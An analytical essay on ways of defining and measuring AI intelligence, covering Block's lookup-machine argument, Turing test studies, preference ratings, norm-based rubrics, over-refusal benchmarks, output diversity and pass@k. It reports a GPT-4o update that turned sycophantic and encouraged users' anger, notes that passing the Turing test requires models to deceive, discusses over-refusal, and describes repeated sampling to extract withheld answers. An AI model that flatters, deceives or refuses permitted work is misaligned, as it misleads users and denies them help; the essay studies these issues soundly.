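The philosopher Ned Block made the most influential objection to this definition in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He improved the definition before attacking it. Read strictly, it made the Turing test infallible, which is the usual problem with operationalism. Block also distrusted the judges, who might reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical, or accept a stupid one. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words, was so convincing that its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

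Block therefore dropped the judge and supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without circularity. He also replaced actual behaviour with capacity, since a paralysed person, or a clever one who pretends to be stupid, is still intelligent. On the improved definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". His argument against it has five steps:

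1. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. A large and clever team could, in principle, list all of these conversations in which one party's replies are sensible throughout.
3. A simple machine could then talk by searching the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It always has a sensible reply, so it meets the definition.
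4. The machine is not intelligent. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever thing it says.
5. The capacity to respond sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its responses.

A critic could deny the fourth step and accuse Block of giving "intelligent" a new meaning. Block answers with a story about a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but nobody who knew his method would call him a genius. People already accept that a performance is misleading when it merely echoes someone else's intelligence. Block holds that a machine that learns and solves problems by general methods still has its own intelligence, even though engineers built it, much as a child's intelligence is its own despite the parents'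 efforts.

Another objection is that the machine is too big to exist. Block roughly estimates that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour of conversation contains 100 sentences, which makes 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. A definition is a claim about a concept, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it. A smaller vocabulary and some tricks would shrink the list, but he concedes that they would only postpone the explosion in its size.

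This reply defeats the definition, but the Turing test can still be good evidence of intelligence, as the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). By Block's figures, a machine that stored one reply for each possible sequence of remarks would run out of entries before the sixth exchange, even if it had as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe, about 10<sup>80</sup>. A real system that talks sensibly for an hour must therefore use a method that needs far less storage than lookup, and such a method, if it works for any remark, is close to what Descartes meant by reason.

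The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. A defender could also add this to the definition by requiring a system to respond sensibly without such a search. Block points out that this requirement concerns what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adds it has accepted his conclusion.

The same concern also arises in practice in AI safety. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, counts a model as unsafe if it makes correct predictions for the wrong reasons. In medicine, such a model may do well on every test case and then fail on a patient who differs from those cases.

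### Machines that pass

For decades, the question of what passing the Turing test would prove was theoretical. It became practical with the experiments in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with a human and an AI system for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. They analyzed 1,023 games.

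Two of the AI models played under two prompts. The short prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. It also included the game's instructions and some recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives each system's win rate, the percentage of games in which the interrogator took it for the human.

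| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 |

A system passes if interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the human. Careless interrogators would produce the same result, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators identified ELIZA as the machine in 77% of games, which shows that they were paying some attention. The evidence for LLaMa is weaker than for GPT-4.5. Undergraduates judged LLaMa to be human in 45% of 108 games, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so they may have done modestly better than chance.

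Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. Reversing every verdict would have identified it correctly 73% of the time, so it differed from people in ways that interrogators noticed but took as signs of a human. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this could count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They answer that real people also vary in how human they seem, and that the test measures how well a speaker matches the interrogator's idea of a human.

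The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model. Passing the test can't be the same as being intelligent, because a few lines about slang did not make GPT-4.5 much more intelligent. In the first section's terms, the prompt was a favourable condition that brought out an ability the model already had. Jones and Bergen defend using it, arguing that every AI system needs some instructions and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. They still find it significant that the models did much worse without the prompt, because that suggests the models could not easily work out for themselves what would seem human.

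The interrogators seldom looked for intelligence as Turing understood it. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited writing style to explain their choices. One of the better clues to the real human was ignorance of something that any AI would know, so a model with wide knowledge had to hide that knowledge. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

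Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games in which every conversation lasted 15 minutes. The extra time helped interrogators identify ELIZA, whose win rate dropped to 17%, but not the language models. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games with the persona prompt, and LLaMa won 56%.

Later work changed the language and the task. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because it is scarcer in training data and its formal and everyday forms differ markedly. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game and had it write its own prompt, which makes it less likely that a pass is due to a researcher's skill. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on language did especially badly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign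 of a human, and the model could write it.

Segersven and Henttonen's measure subtracts wrong verdicts from right ones and divides by the total, which gives 0.03. With 36 judges, the 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so the study can't rule out that judges are right considerably more often than wrong. It also lacked a weak opponent such as ELIZA to check whether the judges could recognize a poor imitation. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game tests whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world. They cite an earlier study in which a model had mastered rock climbers' slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

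Wellyanto and colleagues tested a system that drew on ten years of one author's messages and tried to pass as that author to the author's friends and colleagues. In 7 of 10 rounds, interrogators chose the system over a human friend who was also impersonating the author, but they chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and testing a single target gives little evidence of how well the method would work for other people.

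A machine can win the Turing test only by deceiving someone, which puts the test in tension with safety. Jones told UC San Diego that it is "a game about lying for the models". If a developer trains a model always to admit that it is an AI, its win rate will fall to about zero, although it can still write everything it could before. Anyone who measured capability by the Turing test would conclude that this training had removed all of the model's capability.

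### What raters prefer

Most users don't need a reply that could pass for a person's, but they do want one they like. Preference leaderboards measure this. On LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena, a visitor types any request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, using a statistical model in which the chance that people prefer model i to model j depends only on the gap between their ratings:

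$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time, excluding ties. The method has an advantage over an exam because the voter wrote the request and knows what it was for. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and then they can't tell a correct reply from a plausible wrong one.

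People may also like a reply because it flatters them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company thought had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in small trials had seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to follow the users' response.

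By the standard of user preference, the update was an improvement, but it lacked honesty. OpenAI said that it had also encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions, which can harm other people as well. A user who is furious with a colleague may enjoy a reply that takes their side and helps them write a cruel email, but this standard doesn't count the colleague's preferences.

Training on preferences can also make a model both safer and more popular, a negative alignment tax, so ratings can still be useful. But the GPT-4o update shows that a high rating can come from agreement as well as from quality, and it's impossible to tell which from the rating alone. The problem grows as models become more persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers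 at raising real donations.

Raters' beliefs about who wrote a reply also affect their verdicts. In the experiments in *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a human or a language model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. They agreed less with justifications they believed to be AI-written, whether or not an AI had written them. In particularly hard moral cases, however, they favoured the model's justifications. LMArena avoids part of this bias because both replies come from AI models, but a comparison of a model with a doctor would not avoid it if raters could guess which was which.

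### What norms require

People can enjoy a reply and still know that it was inappropriate. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) try to explain what makes a reply inappropriate. Their theory starts from conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. Some conventions govern sanctions, meaning expressions of approval or disapproval. In their theory, a behaviour is a norm when a convention that holds widely among strangers leads people to approve of it or disapprove of its opposite. A fantasy-writing assistant may describe violence that would be inappropriate in a kindergarten, because the two communities would react differently.

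On this account, appropriateness is partly arbitrary, can change over time, and depends on relationships. Friends can joke with insults that would offend a stranger, and two friends can change what is appropriate between them, whereas only collective action changes a norm. Leibo and colleagues prefer this account to the usual idea of aligning an AI system with someone's goals. They argue that societies work even though their members want different things, because shared norms help them prevent and settle conflicts.

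An examiner who adopts this standard has to choose a community and find out what it approves of. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, relies on 262 physicians. They wrote specific criteria for judging replies to 5,000 health conversations, such as whether the model tells a user with certain symptoms to seek emergency care. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points. Another language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

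A rubric of this kind can penalise a reply that pleases a patient but endangers them, which a popularity vote can't do reliably. But it can only include norms that someone has written down. Leibo and colleagues distinguish these explicit norms from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, which people recognise without being able to state a common rule. A patient may notice that a reply sounds cold even when it meets every criterion, so user ratings can still reveal problems the rubric misses.

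Norms can also protect people outside the conversation. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, holds that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting in which the information was given. A patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist but not to an employer. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah et al., 2023) reports tests of models on such cases. GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of the situations where people would have kept it to themselves, and ChatGPT did so in 57%. These models are old, but the method shows how an examiner can take into account the interests of someone who isn't there to rate the reply.

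Conforming to norms guarantees neither good behaviour nor truth. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that norms can stabilise bad behaviour, and they mention efforts to change the norms that contribute to child marriage. A system that conformed perfectly to those norms would count as appropriate by this standard, even though it would be harmful by most others.

They describe a study in which diverse groups agreed that chatbots should put factuality first. They suspect the agreement was shallower than it looked, because the groups would probably have disagreed about which statements were facts, such as who won the 2020 US election. In their theory, rules of evidence are also norms, and no community's rules are better than another's from a neutral point of view. This theory may help explain why people disagree, but it is a poor basis for scoring a medical model. A drug interaction is just as dangerous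 in a community that doesn't believe in it, so an examiner who cares about the patient has to check facts separately.

### One refusal, three verdicts

The three standards often agree, but they tend to give different results when a model refuses a request. Suppose someone asks a general-purpose chatbot how many of their sleeping tablets would be too many. The model might give a number, decline and suggest a doctor, or do something more helpful than either. The scores below are invented, and the first two are out of 10.

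| Reply | Rater | Clinician | Safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a number of tablets and nothing else | 8 | 3 | Fail |
| Declines and suggests seeing a doctor | 2 | 4 | Pass |
| Asks whether the person has taken any, gives the limit on the label and explains how to get urgent help | 6 | 9 | Pass |

The rater is a careful user who can't sleep and wants a number, so they find the refusal annoying and the longest reply a little fussy. The clinician doesn't know who is asking. A refusal wastes time if the person has already taken too many, and a bare number could help them die if they are thinking of suicide. The safety policy forbids the model from stating an overdose amount, so a refusal fully complies.

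If the developer trains the model to refuse instead of giving the number, the safety result changes from fail to pass. A team that measures capability by preference would see a 6-point fall and report a heavy alignment tax, while a team that uses the clinician's rubric would report a 1-point gain. If the developer teaches the model the third reply instead, preference falls by only 2 points and the clinical score rises by 6. Much of the apparent loss of capability in this case comes from using refusal, a crude way to make the model safe.

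The scores would change again if a nurse asked the question through a hospital's own system. The number might then be what the nurse wanted, and the refusal could be the worst of the three replies. The participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophe in another. Their report adds that safety may involve several criteria that can't be reduced to a single scale. A developer who averaged the three verdicts would hide the disagreement without resolving it.

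The safety policy gives the refusal and the more helpful reply the same mark, so a developer who looks only at that mark has no reason to prefer the more helpful reply. Over-refusal tests are meant to provide one. *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). It also includes 200 harmful prompts, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *OR-Bench* (2024), by Cui and colleagues, works the same way on a larger scale, with 600 harmful prompts and 80,000 harmless ones that language models generated, about 1,000 of which are especially hard.

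These tests again rely on an answer key, because their designers decide beforehand that each prompt is harmless and that refusing it is a mistake. That works well for the Python process, where the wording alone shows that the prompt is harmless, but less well for the sleeping tablets, because the same question can come from a nurse, a worried parent or someone in despair. To test whether a model responds to context, designers would have to present the question with each of those backgrounds and check that the reply changes in the right way.

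## Intelligence as producing varied outputs

Accuracy and appropriateness both score one reply at a time, so a system with a single good reply to each prompt can get full marks. Another operational definition looks at a system's range. It identifies intelligence with output diversity, which is how much a system's outputs to the same prompt differ from one another in content. A tester can draw k outputs to each prompt, group those that mean the same and count the groups:

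$$V_k = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\text{number of different meanings among } k \text{ outputs to } x]$$

By this definition, the system with the higher count is more intelligent.

### Why variety looks like intelligence

In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky built on Descartes' argument about machines and language. He held that ordinary language use is unbounded, because people constantly say and understand sentences they have never met before. He also held that it is free of stimulus control, meaning that a speaker's surroundings don't determine what they will say. Someone looking at a painting might say that it is Dutch, that it hangs too low or that it clashes with the wallpaper. Yet what people say is usually appropriate, and listeners can see the point of a remark they didn't expect.

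The psychologist J. P. Guilford complained in 1950 that intelligence tests neglected creativity. Most of their questions had one right answer and called for what he named convergent thinking. Divergent thinking produces many answers to an open question. In his Alternate Uses test, people list uses for a common object such as a brick, and the examiner considers how many uses they list, how varied the uses are and how unusual. Someone who lists ten buildings to make from bricks has given many uses of the same kind. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers now give this test to language models, along with a task that asks for words as unrelated to each other as possible.

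Neither man thought that variety was enough. Chomsky required the remarks to be appropriate, and Guilford treated divergent thinking as one ability among many.

### A random text generator

Varied output is not sufficient for intelligence. A program that picks every character at random is plainly not intelligent, yet it prints a hundred different strings when given the same question a hundred times, and its output is unbounded and free of stimulus control.

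A measure of variety should count only outputs that suit the prompt. Requiring grammatical output is not enough, because a program that ignored the prompt and printed random sentences from a library would still score well. The outputs must also differ in substance, so ten rewordings of one joke should count as one output. Variety is useful when a prompt asks for cat names, but not when it asks for seven times eight, which has only one correct answer.

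A workable definition therefore has to count only acceptable outputs and account for how many the prompt allows. Someone has to decide which outputs are acceptable, using an answer key or a judge, so variety can supplement the definitions based on accuracy and appropriateness but can't replace them.

### Choi's formula

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to state the missing conditions mathematically. Choi defines the intelligence density of a system S as

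$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}$$

C(S) is the length of a complete description of the system, such as the size of a program or of a neural network's weights. N(S) is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs. Independence is defined using Kolmogorov complexity, K(o), the length of the shortest program that produces the output o. Two outputs o and o′ are independent if K(o | o′) ≈ K(o) and K(o′ | o) ≈ K(o′), meaning that having either one doesn't make the shortest description of the other much shorter.

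Choi focuses less on the density itself than on how it changes as the tasks grow. A system "knows" a domain if N increases without limit while C stays fixed. For example, a table of the 100 products of single digits takes about 700 bits, and a table with 10,000 entries takes about 70,000, so the density falls as the table grows. The multiplication method taught in schools takes about 800 bits, including the small table, and works for numbers of any length. Its density is about 6.6n/800 for n-digit numbers, which rises without limit. A version of Block's lookup machine that stores a reply for each of 10<sup>400</sup> conversations needs about 10<sup>403</sup> bits, so its density is only about 10<sup>−400</sup>.

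N counts outputs across different inputs, which is closer to Chomsky's unboundedness than to Guilford's divergent thinking. A calculator program always gives the same answer to the same sum, so its outputs to any one prompt don't vary, but it can still meet Choi's definition of knowing arithmetic.

The formula leaves out correctness, as Choi acknowledges. A multiplication program with a faulty carry rule has the same density as a sound one, and Choi would call it "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer, not an unintelligent one". A source of truly random numbers also meets the criterion, though a pseudo-random generator doesn't, because it computes each number from the last by a short rule. Choi concedes that the random source qualifies and resorts to correctness as a separate test.

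A further quantity, contextuality, is supposed to bring correctness in:

$$\mathcal{X}(o \mid x) = \frac{1}{K(o \mid x)}$$

Here x is everything the system has produced so far, so an output has high contextuality if the context almost determines it. Choi argues that such an output must also be independent of unrelated ones, and that this single condition therefore covers both correctness and independence. But an output can be predictable without being correct. The program with the faulty carry rule follows its rule as consistently as the correct program does, and a model that repeats its last sentence forever is even more predictable. A good joke is hard to predict, so it would have lower contextuality than the output of either the faulty program or the repeating model.

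A program that prints back whatever the user types is a harder case for the main formula. Its description is tiny and its outputs are as varied and independent as its inputs, so it meets the criterion for knowing. Choi could reply that the program does know its domain, which is copying, since the measure is always relative to a domain. But the program also has a far higher density than a human brain, whose description Choi puts at around 10<sup>14</sup> bits. Choi accepts that specialised machines have higher densities and regards this as a trade-off between density and breadth. The formula therefore separates rules from lookup tables, but it can't sensibly rank a chatbot against a person. No benchmark can apply it exactly either, because no program can compute K in general. Choi relies on skilled interrogators to judge whether a system is following a rule.

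### Counting meanings

Practical measures of variety usually start from entropy. If a model gives answer i with probability p<sub>i</sub>, the entropy of its answers is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The Shannon entropy H of a model's answers is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and highest if all its answers are equally likely. With natural logarithms, e<sup>H</sup> is the effective number of answers. Four equally likely answers count as 4, but if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, they count as about 1.2.

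Measured variety depends on what counts as a different answer, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Researchers therefore often group answers by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups, which they call semantic entropy. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. All ten answers about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds had the same meaning, that the seeds pass through harmlessly. Answers about what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride split between "The British are coming!" and "The Regulars are coming out".

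Grouping answers is partly subjective because the result depends on how similarity is measured. When Liu grouped answers by the pairs of letters they shared, all ten fell into one group on 40% of the questions. When Liu compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, all ten fell into one group on 79%.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, defined difference by its value to a user. Two outputs count as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names adds nothing. The team labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by this rule and trained a small model to imitate the labels. It agreed with people on 79% of the pairs set aside for testing. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, such as requests to tell a riddle, name a capital city in Africa or roll an imaginary 20-sided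 die. One score is the number of different outputs in ten. Another, called utility, also takes quality into account:

$$U_k = \frac{1-r}{1-r^k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i$$

The quality of output i is u<sub>i</sub>, from 1 to 10, and n<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the output is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The user's patience, r, is the chance that they ask for another output. The benchmark sets r at 0.8, so early outputs count for more. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would have a utility of 2.2 out of 10. Random strings at the lowest quality would get at most 1, even if every string counted as new.

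| Model | Different outputs in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The numbers in the names of the Llama and Gemma models give their size in billions of parameters. The smallest model had the most variety but low utility, much as one would expect from the random generator. But the 2-billion-parameter Gemma had the highest utility of all 20 models tested, ahead of a Gemma model more than ten times its size. These models are now old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. It still shows that a larger model, which would normally do better on exams, can be less useful to someone who wants several ideas.

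Zhang and colleagues also had eight members of their own team answer 100 of the prompts, and these answers were more varied than those of most models. But this compares eight people with one model asked repeatedly, and one person asked ten times for the best book ever written would probably repeat themselves too. The comparison is fair if the worry is that millions of people will consult the same model instead of one another, but it provides little evidence about whether the model is less creative than an individual.

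### Do all models say the same thing?

Jiang and colleagues also compared different models with one another. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests, chosen from 26,000 that real users had typed, and measured the similarity of the responses' embeddings, where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In their best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, most responses were versions of "time is a river" and a smaller group compared time to a weaver. They call this convergence the Artificial Hivemind and regard it as a long-term safety risk, because constant exposure to similar outputs could make people's thinking more alike.

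Any two sensible responses to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so a similarity of 0.8 between them is less striking than the figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests suggests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison by pairing responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, though much less than the comparison with unrelated requests implied. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the figure for unrelated requests as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline.

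Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled the metaphors in some of the original data. About 90% of the responses used a river, and the rest used various rare metaphors, such as weaving (3%). People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing how people write. Nobody knows, because neither team has a matched set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected most submissions came from language models.

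Changing the prompt could raise the measured diversity. When the prompt cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings of a model's responses spread over 66% more effective dimensions. Among classifiable responses, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance. A diversity score based on embeddings can therefore rise a great deal while the number of distinct ideas hardly changes.

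### Several attempts at one task

For tasks with checkable answers, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability q, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. In practice, evaluators make n attempts, at least as many as k, and count the c successes. They then calculate the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include a success:

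$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose system A always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 0.60. System B solves every task with probability 0.4 on each independent attempt, so its pass@1 is 0.40, but its pass@10 is 1 − 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.994. B's pass@2 is 0.64, which is already higher than A's 0.60.

Which system is more capable depends on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. A programmer whose software tests each attempt is better off with B, because it will almost always produce a working program within ten tries. A patient who asks one medical question and can't check the reply would do better with A.

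Variety raises pass@k only when at least one of the outputs is correct. On the tasks it can't do, A could give a different wrong answer every time without changing its score. A model can also score well by luck. Random guessing on questions with four options has a pass@10 of 94%. Answers to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. With enough attempts, even the random text generator would score close to 100%. A high pass@k is good evidence of ability only if k is small compared with the number of possible answers, or if someone also checks the working.

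### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Pass@k is central to a dispute about how models improve at reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

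Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but reduces the number it can solve at all. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the models' working on AIME problems that the models rarely solved. The untrained model had found valid reasoning for five of six such problems, and the trained model for four of six.

Later work has both supported and challenged this conclusion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised one model's pass@1 by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, and calls the answer "decisive". That drop is one problem in 30, which is weak evidence for a decisive answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that a model can practise sub-tasks it can already solve and combine them to solve problems it previously could not. It cites experiments with artificial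 puzzles in which pass@k rose substantially after training.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training might stall. A model earns no reward on problems it never solves, so it learns nothing from the problems that require new reasoning. As its title indicates, the paper's remedy is a curriculum, which means choosing the order of the training problems. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), argues that reinforcement learning sharpens skills a model already has, but may unlock new ones on problems at the edge of its competence.

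In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined how RL training changes a model's choice of each token (a word or part of one). The training had raised a small model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's top choice wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

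These results suggest that training does more than concentrate probability on outputs the model already favoured. When Zhang and colleagues made the untrained model favour its own most probable text more strongly, it did no better on AIME than when it always chose its most likely next token. The trained model was making a few choices that the untrained one would not normally make. The gain in accuracy also did not require all of the loss in variety. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, although the mixture takes a lot of computation because both models run at every step.

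The dispute is partly about the word "ability". Training clearly added ability if the word means reliable success, but the original models already had most of it if rare successes count. The remaining factual question is whether training can help a model solve problems that the original would not solve in any practical number of attempts, and the results on artificial puzzles suggest that it can. Yue and colleagues' result does not prove a permanent limit, because they tested fairly small models and attributed the limit to current training methods rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

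### How preference training narrows outputs

Training on preferences can also reduce variety, as Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023. Liu has since measured this effect by comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with tuned versions of the same models. Liu drew ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped them by the letter-pair method.

Two of the comparisons also separate the stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to favour the one marked as better. Zephyr and Tulu 3 are published recipes for these stages.

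| Model and stage | Questions with all ten answers in one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| After Zephyr's fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| After Zephyr's DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| After Tulu 3's fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| After Tulu 3's DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

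Liu identifies DPO as the main cause, but the table supports this only weakly. Under the Zephyr recipe, the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at each stage. The number of questions with a single group rose more after DPO, but only from three to eight. Under the Tulu 3 recipe, the last stage restored most of the variety that fine-tuning had removed, and the final model did not differ reliably from the base model. Qwen lost by far the most variety, but its developer has not released a version from between the two stages, so outsiders can't tell which stage caused the loss. The recipe evidently matters a lot, and preference training doesn't have to reduce a model's variety much.

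The size of the effect also depends on answer length. Liu's main tests cut answers off at 40 tokens. In a smaller test of 50 questions, the tuned Qwen model's ten answers all fell into one group on 32% of questions at that length, but on only 8% at 200 tokens. Some of that drop comes from the way similarity is measured, because longer texts share fewer of their letter pairs.

Less variety may be an improvement on factual questions. A model that gives the answer that watermelon seeds are harmless each of the ten times it is asked is better than one that gives nine other answers. But less variety would be a loss for someone who asked for ten riddles.

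### When agreement hides a guess

A model may repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one, and some safety checks would miss the error. These checks ask a model the same question several times and treat differing answers as a sign of uncertainty, on the assumption that a model's answers are consistent unless it is making them up. They would catch the model that gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, but not if training had taught it to give the same wrong date every time.

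Liu found that all ten answers to a question fall into one group often enough to matter. Every such question gets a disagreement score of zero, so the check can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Liu calls this loss the alignment tax, a narrower use of the term than the usual one. Token entropy, which is computed within each answer and measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, worked better on these questions. Given a right and a wrong answer from them, token entropy was higher for the wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

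That is still a poor safeguard. Token entropy worked better on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, where keeping only the lowest-entropy half of the answers raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. But selecting answers by length alone raised it to 96.0%. Liu tested open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the figures may be quite different for larger ones.

Asking several models instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes. Jiang and colleagues warn that models with similar training may not provide real diversity, and the voting models in the radiology study sometimes all made the same mistake. A developer who uses one model to check another's work faces the same problem.

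### When one bad output is enough

Variety can also make a model more dangerous, because a user who keeps trying sees more of what it can produce. If each output has a probability p of being harmful, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful output in k attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful output (p = 0.01), the chance of at least one in 100 attempts (k = 100) is about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the developer would have to reduce p to about 0.0001. The formula is the same as for pass@k, with a harmful output in place of a correct one. An attacker can get instructions that the model usually withholds by sampling repeatedly, which is also how system B finds a working program.

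A test that takes one output per prompt can miss the risk that a model will respond harmfully if a prompt is repeated. Suppose model C always responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and never to the others, while model D has a 1% chance of responding harmfully to any prompt. Both have a measured rate of 1%. If the tester tries each prompt 100 times, C still responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, but D responds harmfully at least once to about 63%.

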